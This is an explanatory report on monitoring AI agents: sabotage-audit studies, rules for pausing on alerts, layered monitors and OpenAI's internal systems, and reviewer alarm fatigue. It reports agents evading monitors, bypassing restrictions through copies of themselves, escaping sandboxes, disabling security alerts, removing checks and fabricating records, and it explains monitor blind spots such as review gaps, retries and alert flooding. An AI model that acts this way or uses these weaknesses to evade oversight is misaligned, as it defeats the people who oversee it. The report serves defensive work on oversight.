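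*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, a study from November 2026, suggests that people can fall far short of this. A human researcher played the part of a misaligned AI system, carrying out ten AI safety projects honestly and then producing 12 sabotaged versions, each meant to reach a misleading conclusion. The 25 auditors performed 104 audits in total, and no auditor saw the same project twice. For each audit, they received the final report, the code, the results, a log of commands and file changes, and two audits written by an AI model. They could also use AI assistants and run experiments with no limit on computing costs.

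Each audit took 90 minutes of active work, and auditors recorded their suspicion after 30, 60 and 90 minutes. The clock could stop while an experiment or an AI assistant was running, so the elapsed time could be longer. The area under the ROC curve was 0.51 after 30 minutes, 0.56 after 60 and 0.59 after 90, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The 95% interval for the final figure runs from 0.37 to 0.77, so it is not clear that the auditors did better than chance or that the extra hour helped.

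At a 50% suspicion threshold, auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones. Their recall was 55% and their false-positive rate 35%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. If 1% of projects were sabotaged and these rates stayed the same, 1.6% of flagged projects would be sabotaged. In the running example, reviewers with these error rates would raise the share of true alerts from 0.9% to 1.4% and would dismiss four of the nine true alerts.

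Auditors rarely found the specific cause either. They fully identified the planted flaw in 17% of 155 opportunities. With half credit for partial answers, their average score was 22%, and combining two audits of the same project raised it to 34%. The higher score assumes that somebody could pick out the correct diagnosis when the two auditors disagreed, and the second audit doubles the reviewing time.

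Research sabotage is probably harder to verify than most alerts. The saboteur was an expert who had unlimited time to think and already knew the honest result. Honest research also contains mistakes, so an auditor who found a flaw still had to decide whether it was deliberate. An alert about an unauthorised login may need no such judgement, because reviewers can check it against the network logs. The auditors' error rates could also change if they expected sabotage in 1% of cases instead of half. But the auditors had more time and better tools than many alert reviewers would have, and they learned the right answer after every audit.

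Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* reports a similar earlier result from 2025, when human annotators averaged 103 minutes per transcript and reached an area under the curve of only 0.65.

Much less is known about the people who review alerts at AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of them. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting known problems in agents' activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays. Such tests probably overstate performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*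 recommends testing reviewers under their normal workload, which would also reveal errors caused by haste.

### When to pause before confirmation

A company can pause suspicious activity while it checks an alert. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is true, *h* the harm per hour that a true incident does while it continues, *c* the cost per hour of pausing, and *T* the number of hours until the reviewers decide. If the company lets the activity continue, the expected harm is *p* × *h* × *T*. If it pauses the activity, the cost is *c* × *T*. It should therefore pause when

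*p* × *h* > *c*.

This is the same comparison as in the cost-based rule for raising an alert, but with costs per hour. In the running example, *p* is 9 in 1,009, so pausing is worthwhile if a true incident would do more than about 112 times as much damage per hour as the pause costs. If pausing a session costs $50 an hour in lost work, the company should pause after an average alert when a true incident would do more than about $5,600 of damage an hour.

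When both losses build up steadily, the verification delay *T* cancels out, so a longer delay makes a wrong decision more harmful but doesn't change which decision is right. The probability that an alert is true matters much more. About 7% of the bell-curve monitor's alerts above 3.72 are true, so for those alerts the required ratio falls from 112 to about 15. Quickly ruling out the obvious false alarms has a similar effect.

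Stopping an internal test usually does little harm because no customer depends on it, so even an unlikely incident can justify a pause. OpenAI decided differently on two occasions in the summer of 2026. On 27 June, its staff let the evaluation continue. On 19 July, the company began stopping evaluations shortly after its first investigation of another alert. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that nothing yet connected this alert to the break-in at Hugging Face, and that the company found the connection the next day. In June, the staff may have underestimated *h* as much as *p*, since they did not know what the agents would go on to do.

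Some harm happens all at once and can't be undone, such as the publication of stolen data. Let *H* be the size of this loss. Let *q* be the probability that, if the alert is true, the loss occurs before the reviewers have confirmed the alert and the company has responded. The company should then pause when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *c* × *T*.

The length of the delay matters here because a longer delay makes the pause more disruptive but also gives the harm more time to occur. Suppose the harm is equally likely to occur at any moment and takes ten hours on average to occur. The probability that it occurs during a five-hour delay is 1 − e^(−5/10), or 39%, compared with about 10% during a one-hour delay.

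If the company knows when the harm will occur, it can postpone the decision. In the earlier example of a three-hour takeover, where cutting off the account takes 10 minutes, reviewers have until minute 170 to confirm the alert. If they need less time than that, *q* is zero and the company doesn't have to pause anything while they check. If they are still undecided as minute 170 approaches, the company has to pause on the evidence it has or accept the risk. Companies rarely know the deadline. If the loss has already happened, a pause can only prevent further harm.

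A pause may also prevent only a fraction *e* of the harm, in which case the company should replace *h* with *e* × *h*, or *H* with *e* × *H*. The response to the July alert shows why *e* can be well below 1. Stopping the evaluations left much of what the agents had built in place. According to OpenAI, responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disable 311 software repositories agents had used to exchange messages. The company had reported all work with the models involved as shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it shut down another version it had overlooked.

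The next table shows how these changes affect the running example when pausing costs $50 an hour and the verification delay is five hours.

| Type of harm | Pause if the harm in a true incident exceeds |
|---|---|
| Steady harm, and the pause stops all of it | $5,600 an hour |
| Steady harm, and the pause stops half of it | $11,200 an hour |
| One irreversible loss, certain to happen before verification ends | $28,000 |
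| One irreversible loss, with a 39% chance of happening before verification ends | $71,000 |
| One irreversible loss that can't happen until after verification and response | no need to pause yet |

Pausing can also have a one-off cost, for example when an experiment has to start again from the beginning. The company should add this cost to the right-hand side of either rule. If the check takes only a few minutes, the one-off cost may be the main reason not to pause.

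If a company leaves outsiders' losses out of *h*, the rule will lead it to pause too rarely. A pause mainly burdens the company and its customers, but the harm may fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face.

### Checking before or after an action

A blocking monitor checks each action before it happens, so it can prevent even the first harmful one, but every harmless action has to wait as well. If an automated check takes two seconds, checking all 20 million daily actions in the running example delays the agents by a combined 11,000 hours or so a day. If the company checks only the 1% of actions that would be hardest to undo, the delay falls to about 110 hours.

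*SARC* recommends that a blocking check take no longer than the action it examines, and it advises against asking a second language model whether an action is acceptable. This can double the time each step takes, and the second model may be as unpredictable as the first. Fixed rules are faster, but they need conditions that a computer can check exactly, such as the amount of a payment. They can also miss a disguised action, as OpenAI's scanner did. Activation probes that take little compute could be a compromise.

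Checking afterwards doesn't slow agents down, and the monitor can use the whole run as evidence, but an agent keeps working until someone stops it. Pistillo and colleagues infer from public documents that AI monitors at leading companies read a conversation within about 30 minutes of its end. Staff then have about 30 minutes to dismiss a flag or pause the activity, although some reviews take much longer. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 180 actions in half an hour.

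A company can combine the two methods by blocking actions that are hard to undo and checking the rest afterwards. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sending people the actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large impact. It is not always obvious which group an action belongs in. For example, reading a file doesn't change it, but if the file contains a password, the agent has then seen the password, which can't be undone.

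When an action needs a person's approval, the company has to decide what happens if nobody answers. In *SARC*'s example, an agent that buys supplies must hold any order of €50,000 or more for a manager's approval, and the system refuses the order if no decision comes within ten minutes. *SARC* requires refusal because approving orders by default would remove human oversight when reviewers are busiest. But if orders joined a five-hour queue, the system would refuse most of them before a manager had looked at them. The company would then have to hire more managers, ask for approval less often or forbid such orders.

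Another weakness of blocking is that it usually stops only one action at a time, so an agent can keep trying other routes at machine speed, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the monitor, an agent that makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A monitor that pauses the whole run after the first blocked attempt leaves the agent only one attempt, but it interrupts many agents that have made an innocent mistake.

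### The case for and against automatic pauses

An automatic pause avoids the wait for a reviewer. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that companies need safeguards that work as fast as the agents. The main objections are that automatic pauses interrupt legitimate work and that someone could trigger them on purpose.

Disruption depends on the false-positive rate and the length of the queue. In the running example, an automatic pause after every alert would interrupt 1,000 harmless sessions a day. With 22 reviewers on duty, each pause would last 54 minutes on average, and harmless sessions would lose about 900 hours a day. That is less than a tenth of the time lost to a two-second check on every action, but it would fall on far fewer users, who would notice it much more. With 21 reviewers, the pauses would keep getting longer.

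A pause does little harm if nobody is waiting for the result. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions within the company spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Other users can't wait, and O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) warn in *Deployment corrections*, a framework for responding to dangers in AI models already in use, that customers may come to depend on a model. They recommend agreeing in advance that the developer may restrict access and preparing fallback systems for customers who would lose service. They also expect developers to hesitate, because restrictions can damage a company's reputation and finances while competitors carry on.

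Their main suggestion is to use restrictions short of a full shutdown. A developer can block particular users, limit how many requests they make, switch off a feature or forbid certain uses. In one of their scenarios, a developer limits requests for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In the pausing rule, a partial restriction has a smaller *c* and often a smaller *e*.

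Suppose that cutting off a suspicious agent's internet access prevents 90% of the harm and costs $5 an hour, because the agent can do most of its work offline. At a precision of 0.9%, the cutoff is worthwhile if a true incident does more than about $620 of harm an hour. Pausing the agent completely prevents the remaining 10% but costs another $45 an hour, so it is worthwhile only if the harm exceeds about $50,000 an hour. For harm between these figures, cutting off only internet access is the better choice.

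Deliberate triggering is a more serious problem because it makes the probabilities behind the rule unreliable. An attacker could plant text in a shared document that makes other people's agents behave suspiciously, so that the monitor pauses them, or flood reviewers with false alerts to hide a real incident. In the running example, 10,000 extra false alerts a day would reduce precision from 0.9% to 0.08%. A pause would then be justified only if the harm it might prevent were more than 1,200 times the harm it causes, instead of 112 times. A company that applied the rule to the average alert would therefore stop pausing during an attack.

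The company can limit this by estimating *p* separately for different alert sources and by treating a sudden flood of alerts as a possible incident in itself. Pistillo and colleagues similarly propose treating a surge of flags that slows reviews as a warning to governments. Restricting a pause to the session that triggered it also makes the pause less useful to an attacker, but gives less protection when agents are working together.

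A time limit on pauses would reduce the damage from false alarms, but an attacker could flood the queue and wait for the limit to expire. The company can avoid this by letting a paused agent resume only reversible work after the time limit, under closer monitoring, and keeping irreversible actions blocked until a person has made a decision.

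## Layered monitoring, from cheap screening to costly investigation

Nearly all the alerts in the running example's review queue are false. A slower, more accurate program could remove most of them before anyone sees them, but running it on a million sessions a day may cost too much. Companies therefore screen every session with a cheap program first and run the slower one only on the sessions that the screen flags.

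### How a second check raises precision

Suppose the company replaces its monitor with two checks. A cheap screen examines every session, with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%. An AI reviewer, a language model that reads the whole session, then examines only the sessions the screen flagged. Its recall is also 95%, but its false-positive rate is 0.1%.

On an average day, the screen flags 9.5 of the ten incidents and 20,000 harmless sessions. If the two checks make independent errors, the AI reviewer then flags about nine of those incidents (95%) and 20 of those harmless sessions (0.1%), for a precision of 31%. The original monitor also caught nine incidents, but with 1,000 false alerts.

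Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio of the screen's alert is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5, and that of the AI reviewer's alert is 0.95 / 0.001 = 950. When errors are independent, the two multiply:

odds after both alerts = odds before × 47.5 × 950.

The odds of an incident rise from 1 in 99,999 to about 0.45 to 1, which is a probability of 31%.

The screen and the AI reviewer are independent if a harmless session flagged by the screen is no more likely to mislead the reviewer than any other harmless session. Checks that read the same text are rarely independent. For example, when a security engineer tests her employer's defences, her commands may look like an attack to both checks.

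If the AI reviewer read all the traffic, it would wrongly flag 1,000 sessions a day. The number of false alerts left after screening depends on how many of those 1,000 the screen also flags.

| Share of the AI reviewer's 1,000 false alarms that the screen also flags | Share of the screen's false alarms that the AI reviewer passes on | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 0.1% | 20 | 31% |
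| 10% | 0.5% | 100 | 8% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 500 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 5% | 1,000 | 0.9% |

In the bottom row, precision is no better than with the original monitor. The screen still saves computation, but it removes none of the AI reviewer's false alarms. A company that tested the AI reviewer only on ordinary traffic would expect 20 false alerts a day and get 1,000. It should therefore test the AI reviewer on sessions that the screen has flagged.

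A later check helps most when it has information the earlier one lacked. A larger model that rereads the engineer's commands may repeat the earlier check's mistake, but a record that her employer approved the test would settle the question.

### The cost in recall, computing and time

A session that one check dismisses never reaches the next, so adding a check to the sequence can't raise recall and usually lowers it. Suppose the company adds an AI investigator, an agent that gathers more evidence about each remaining alert. It recognises 95% of true alerts and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. With independent errors, the whole sequence looks like this:

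| Check | Sessions examined a day | True alerts left | False alerts left | Precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 20,000 | 0.05% | 95% |
| AI reviewer | 20,000 | 9.0 | 20 | 31% | 90% |
| AI investigator | 29 | 8.6 | 1 | 90% | 86% |

The AI investigator removes 19 of the 20 false alerts, but it also causes about one more missed incident every two days. This loss would be smaller if the investigator and the screen tended to miss the same incidents. If the investigator failed to recognise only incidents that the screen had already missed, their combined recall would be 95% instead of 90%.

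The whole sequence can't have higher recall than the screen, so the screen should flag generously. Its false alarms mainly use computing power, because an AI reviewer reads them first. If the AI reviewer costs 10 cents a session and the investigator $10 a case, reviewing every session would cost $100,000 a day. Reviewing only the 20,000 flagged sessions would cost $2,000, and investigating the 29 that remain after review would cost another $290.

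Lowering the screen's threshold might raise its recall to 99% and its false-positive rate to 5%. The company would then spend about $3,300 more a day and catch one more incident about every three days, which comes to roughly $9,000 per extra incident. Whether the extra spending is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed incident would cause, as in the cost-based rule for raising an alert.

An extra check takes time but can still shorten the verification delay. If one person is always on duty and needs 30 minutes per alert on average, the 29 alerts from the AI reviewer would take an average of 76 minutes each, including the wait. If the investigator spends ten minutes on each alert and passes on about ten a day, the average falls to 48 minutes. This doesn't help with true alerts that the investigator dismisses, because they never reach the person on duty.

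### Probes in front of misuse classifiers

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a description of a misuse monitor that begins with an activation probe. Anthropic's version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, runs a probe on all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second stage. That stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate language-model classifier, giving them roughly equal weight.

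The probe passed 5.5% of live traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. If the probe had refused everything it flagged, it would have blocked about one request in 18. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of Anthropic's exchange classifier, which reads every answer together with its question. Sending only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage would by itself reduce computation to about an eighteenth, so the second stage probably also uses less computation per exchange than the exchange classifier.

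The system also seems to miss less than its predecessors. Anthropic's human testers found 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand queries, compared with 0.009 for the exchange classifier and 0.019 for the earlier classifiers. In 1,700 hours of testing, they found no universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly any question. But 0.005 per thousand is only one discovery per 200,000 queries, so one or two more could change the comparison.

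Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier make somewhat different mistakes. In a strict sequence of yes-or-no checks, the probe's score only determines whether an exchange reaches the second stage. Anthropic's second stage also uses the score itself, so a very high probe score can make up for a borderline classifier score.

Google DeepMind's version, by Kramár and colleagues, detects requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averages its signal over a whole input can miss a short harmful passage when the input is long. Ten harmful words in a 10,000-word document, for example, make up only 0.1% of the average. Simple averaging probes missed 99% of attacks hidden in long inputs. The team's best design, which averages over windows of ten tokens (words or parts of words) and uses the highest average, missed 3% of them.

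Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade in which the probe passed 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash did when it read all the traffic, at about a twelfth of the cost. This can happen when the probe is right about some cases that Flash gets wrong. However, known methods of disguising a request still worked more than 1% of the time against every monitor they tested.

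Both papers deal with users who try to get harmful help. Neither tests whether a model could learn during training to hide its own misconduct from a probe.

### OpenAI's monitor of March 2026

OpenAI at first used an expensive monitor to check nearly everything its own coding agents did. It reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, was reviewing 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The monitor received a full record of what the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning and tool calls, and sent more severe cases to people within 30 minutes.

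It found agents encoding commands so that other monitors would not recognise them, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. Some agents wrote text designed to manipulate the user, as if the user were another AI model.

The number of moderate alerts, roughly 1,000, is not enough to calculate the monitor's precision, because many came from deliberate tests by staff. Suppose 600 came from tests, 100 from real misbehaviour and 300 from mistakes by the monitor. Precision would be 70% if tests count as true alerts, 10% if they count as false alerts and 25% if the company excludes them.

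Recall is even harder to estimate. The monitor caught every case that employees reported, but catching ten out of ten, for example, would show with 95% confidence only that recall was above 74%.

The coverage figure also needs care. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, says they looked at Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that about 10% of the traffic that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July. One weakness was that reviews began only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could go unreviewed indefinitely. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses the testers found.

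### OpenAI's four layers of October 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a larger system with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. The system looks for misalignment, meaning behaviour the company does not intend, such as deceiving a user or exceeding permissions.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as many cases as possible, even though this produces false alarms. It also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag, because it is still evaluating whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

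Such a sample can take up most of the next layer's time. In the running example, the screen leaves about 980,000 sessions a day unflagged, so a 5% sample would add 49,000 sessions to the 20,000 flagged ones. If errors are independent, the AI reviewer would raise 49 more false alerts a day, and precision would fall from 31% to 12%. The sample would recover one of the screen's missed incidents about every six weeks.

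The sample is mainly useful for helping to estimate what the screen misses and for measuring how much the mistakes of the screen and the AI reviewer overlap. If half of the reviewer's false alarms were on sessions that the screen had also wrongly flagged, the reviewer would wrongly flag 2.5% of the harmless sessions that the screen had flagged but only 0.05% of the harmless sessions in the sample. The company could see a difference that large within a day.

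Layer 1 is an AI reviewer that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. Traffic skips the probes and goes straight to this layer if it comes from internal Codex use or from frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its most advanced models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. NDTV Profit attributes this exception to the sensitivity of the probes. The exception makes monitoring this traffic more expensive, but it prevents a weak probe from screening out an incident before it reaches the reviewer.

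For these two kinds of traffic, the AI reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would limit how long an agent can work without review.

Layer 2 is an investigative agent that can read the monitored agent's full history, look up the purpose of an evaluation and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. The information it gathers can clear up a false alarm that two readers of the same transcript would both raise.

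OpenAI runs separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for cases that may need immediate intervention, such as an escape from a sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying, even if it poses no immediate danger. Separating them lets each have its own threshold, which is useful because a false alarm from the security investigator may wake somebody up, while one from the alignment investigator only wastes some research time.

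Layer 3 compares the agent's record with evidence from outside the conversation, including network logs, other system data and earlier incidents. This layer covers sensitive work such as evaluations, reinforcement learning and internal Codex use. The security investigator uses the evidence to decide whether to alert a person. For workloads without Layer 3, the security investigator in Layer 2 can alert people directly.

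OpenAI monitors every evaluation, reinforcement learning run and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to Diario TI. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most work by other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Coverage matters as much as layering, because OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

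OpenAI has disclosed several incidents from its internal traffic, including the agent that switched off security alerts and the one that reached an outside chatbot through DNS in September. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company also tracks the number of misalignment flags during training, and uses changes in that number to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

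Such changes can reveal misbehaviour only if it is fairly common. If incidents in the running example doubled from ten to 20 a day, the original monitor would raise only nine more alerts a day, while chance typically moves its daily total by about 32.

### When an alert reaches a person

If paging is on, a high-priority security alert typically reaches OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes of the first alert. With a check every 30 minutes, the teams would therefore learn of an incident within about 45 minutes of its start, provided that the first check detected it and the later layers confirmed it. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape.

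However, there are still too many false alarms to keep paging on all the time. Diario TI reports that alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other workloads can do so only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched paging off for internal Codex traffic.

These limits can matter far more than the 15 minutes. If staff worked nine to five on weekdays and alerts arrived evenly through the week, about three-quarters would come outside working hours. The average alert would wait about 15 hours before anyone saw it, and one raised on Friday evening would wait until Monday.

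Even a precision of 31% may be too low to justify paging someone at night. The running example's two checks would leave 29 alerts a day, or one every 50 minutes. Adding the AI investigator would reduce this to about ten a day, nearly all of them true.

Some critical alerts can already pause a workload automatically. OpenAI is also developing a safeguard that pauses the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would limit the damage when a true alert comes at night, but a false alarm on Friday evening could stop harmless work for the whole weekend.

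The published timings cover only alerts that reached people, not incidents that the layers missed, so they do not measure how often the system catches incidents. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but its October post gives no detection rates.

### Monitoring customers' agents

OpenAI runs a version of the system on customers' tool use with models that exceed its critical threshold for cybersecurity. This version does not routinely send cases to OpenAI staff. Where the product allows it, the system can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

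The customer therefore does the final check. This spreads the work over many people, and a user may know at once whether an odd action was intended. But the verification delay depends on how quickly each customer responds, and a small company may have nobody to receive an alert at night.

Coverage is also narrower, since the system examines only some kinds of request from customers' own software. When OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data, the monitor may have less context, which would make an incident spread over several sessions harder to recognise.

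### Models that monitor similar models

In OpenAI's March system, an AI model monitored agents that might run on the same model or a closely related one. One objection was that a scheming model might not report a copy of itself. A researcher on the project agreed this was a concern and said OpenAI checked every run several times with different monitors, including older models.

Extra monitors help less if they miss the same incidents. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of incidents, and an alert from any one of them is enough to catch an incident. If their errors were independent, all three would miss only 0.1% of incidents. But if half of each monitor's misses came from a group of incidents that none of them could detect, all three would miss about 5%, and adding more monitors of the same kind would not reduce this figure.

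Models can share such blind spots without colluding, because models from one company may have learned from similar data, and a small model trained to imitate a large one may copy its mistakes. Older or smaller models are more likely to make different errors, but they may also make more errors. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that used GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those that used its sister models Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol.

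Different models can also fail together because they read the same evidence. OpenAI's AI reviewer and investigators all use the agent's written reasoning. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

Training could make this worse. If a model receives a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it, as OpenAI has observed in earlier work. The model would then keep the kinds of misconduct that the monitors miss, and recall would fall even if nobody changed the monitors. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training example, and keeps the example in the training data.

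Evidence from different sources offers more protection. An agent can omit a plan from its written reasoning but still leave a record of a connection in the network logs, as long as it can't alter them. Activation probes don't depend on the agent's written account either, but if developers train them on labels from an AI reviewer, the probes may learn the reviewer's mistakes. Other safeguards can limit the harm when every monitor fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* combines monitoring with sandboxes and safeguards that block actions.

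To find out how often all the layers fail together, a company has to follow the same incidents through the whole system, because separate tests of each layer can't show whether the layers miss the same incidents. OpenAI now uses AI auditors that change tasks and environments to provoke misconduct, which also lets it test whether its safeguards would catch that misconduct. The misconduct they have provoked includes using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked the model's progress, and fabricating replacements for lost records without telling the user.

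## How people respond to frequent false alarms

The last check in a layered system is usually a person, and most of the alerts they see may be false. This can cause at least four different problems, which people often group under the term "alarm fatigue".

| Problem | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Overload | Alerts arrive faster than people can check them, so they wait or get a hurried look. |
| Cry-wolf effect | People have learned that most alarms are false, so they respond slowly or not at all. |
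| Low-prevalence misses | People do check, but overlook true incidents because they so rarely see one. |
| Over-trust | People stop looking for incidents as long as the monitor is silent. |

A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. If the company in the running example discarded half its alerts at random, its reviewers would have twice as much time for each remaining alert. But 99.1% of those alerts would still be false, so reviewers would have just as much reason to distrust them. Overload causes the review queues described earlier, but the other three problems can occur even when reviewers have plenty of time.

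### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish between how people respond to an alarm and how they respond to its absence. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. Ideally, compliance would depend on the monitor's precision, and reliance on how rarely it misses dangerous activity.

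In the running example, 0.9% of alerts are true, and about one in a million unflagged sessions is an incident. A well-informed reviewer would therefore expect nearly every alert to be false and nearly every unflagged session to be free of incidents. She might still check every alert because missing an incident would do so much harm. For this reason, *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* treats compliance and reliance as observable behaviour that need not reflect a person's trust in the system.

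### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

Designers often set alarm thresholds very low so that they miss as few dangers as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the usual result, in which repeated false alarms reduce operators' trust and make them slower or less willing to respond.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied responses to false alarms by warning people that they were about to receive an electric shock. He examined their fear and whether they took protective action. They had three minutes to act, with several warnings in succession, but most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. People who decide this early have to rely on what they already believe about the alarm, so previous false alarms could strongly influence their decision.

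Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often people respond to unreliable alarms. They gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

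Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random 75% of them will be right 62.5% of the time, while someone who responds to all of them will be right 75% of the time. In the running example, a team that matched would check only nine of its 1,009 daily alerts. If it picked them at random, it would find a true one about every 12 days, although nine true alerts arrive every day. Bliss and colleagues did not test precision anywhere near this low, so real reviewers might behave differently.

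False alarms can also affect people who keep responding. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In half of the 80 main trials, the gauge left its safe range, and the student had to press a key. Three of the four groups had an automated alarm. The researchers told students with an imperfect alarm which kind of mistake to expect.

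| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Failures with no alarm | Sensitivity | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40 | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

Sensitivity measures how well the students distinguished failures from normal readings. Students who received false alarms had lower sensitivity than students with no alarm, even though their alarm caught every failure. They still confirmed 93% of the true alarms, but took about four times as long as students with a perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also confirmed 35% of the false alarms.

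The false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. This group could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. But their joystick control during silent periods was worse than that of students with a perfect alarm, which suggests they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that the extra alarms may have been distracting, that people may have lost trust in the whole system because false alarms are more noticeable than misses, or that they may have checked the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm.

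The experiment had only about eight students in each group and 0.8 false alarms for each true one, compared with 111 in the running example. An AI reviewer may also have no second task to neglect. Still, the experiment shows that an alarm with perfect recall can leave people worse at detecting failures than no alarm.

### Missing incidents because they are rare

A reviewer who examines every alert can still miss the true ones. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

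About 1% of the alerts in the running example are true, so its reviewers are close to the harder condition. If they missed 30% of the nine true alerts each day, they would recognise 6.3, and overall recall would be 63%. If they missed 7%, they would recognise 8.4, and overall recall would be 84%. Layered monitoring saves reviewers time, and by raising precision it may also make them more likely to recognise the true alerts.

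*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss rare targets. Rarity had no consistent effect on how well people could tell targets from other things, but it made them demand much more evidence before reporting a target. In ROC terms, rarity moves people to a stricter threshold on the same curve. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, though small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, so the true average may be lower. Professionals' shifts were not reliably smaller than novices'.

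A stricter threshold can be justified. Under the cost-based rule for raising an alert, a fall in the base rate from 50% to 1% makes the required likelihood ratio 99 times as high if the costs stay the same. A stricter threshold becomes harmful when a miss is far worse than a false alarm and reviewers don't lower their threshold to account for this.

People showed a larger shift when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. People who review AI alerts often never learn whether they were right, so laboratory studies may overstate how much these reviewers miss. Reviewers may also flag too much. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people without feedback broadened a category as examples of it became rarer. Someone reviewing AI alerts who hardly ever sees a serious incident might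 similarly start to count minor rule-breaking as one.

Most of the studies used prevalences between 2% and 5%. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from a phone game about airport screening to study much rarer targets, and found that players detected them very poorly. In the running example, a company with nine kinds of incident, each producing one true alert a day, would face a similar problem because each kind would make up only 0.1% of its alerts.

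### Trusting a silent monitor

People notice false alarms easily, but they may not discover a miss for months. People who monitor an automated system often check it too rarely to catch its failures, a pattern researchers call complacency. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, both experts and novices become complacent, and complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment it describes, people caught more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand.

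In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students in the miss-prone group wrongly accepted their alarm's silence only 5% of the time when it missed a failure, so they were not complacent. But they knew that the alarm missed failures, and it missed 80% of them. In the running example, the monitor misses one incident a day among nearly a million unflagged sessions, so staff would hardly ever have a reason to doubt its silence.

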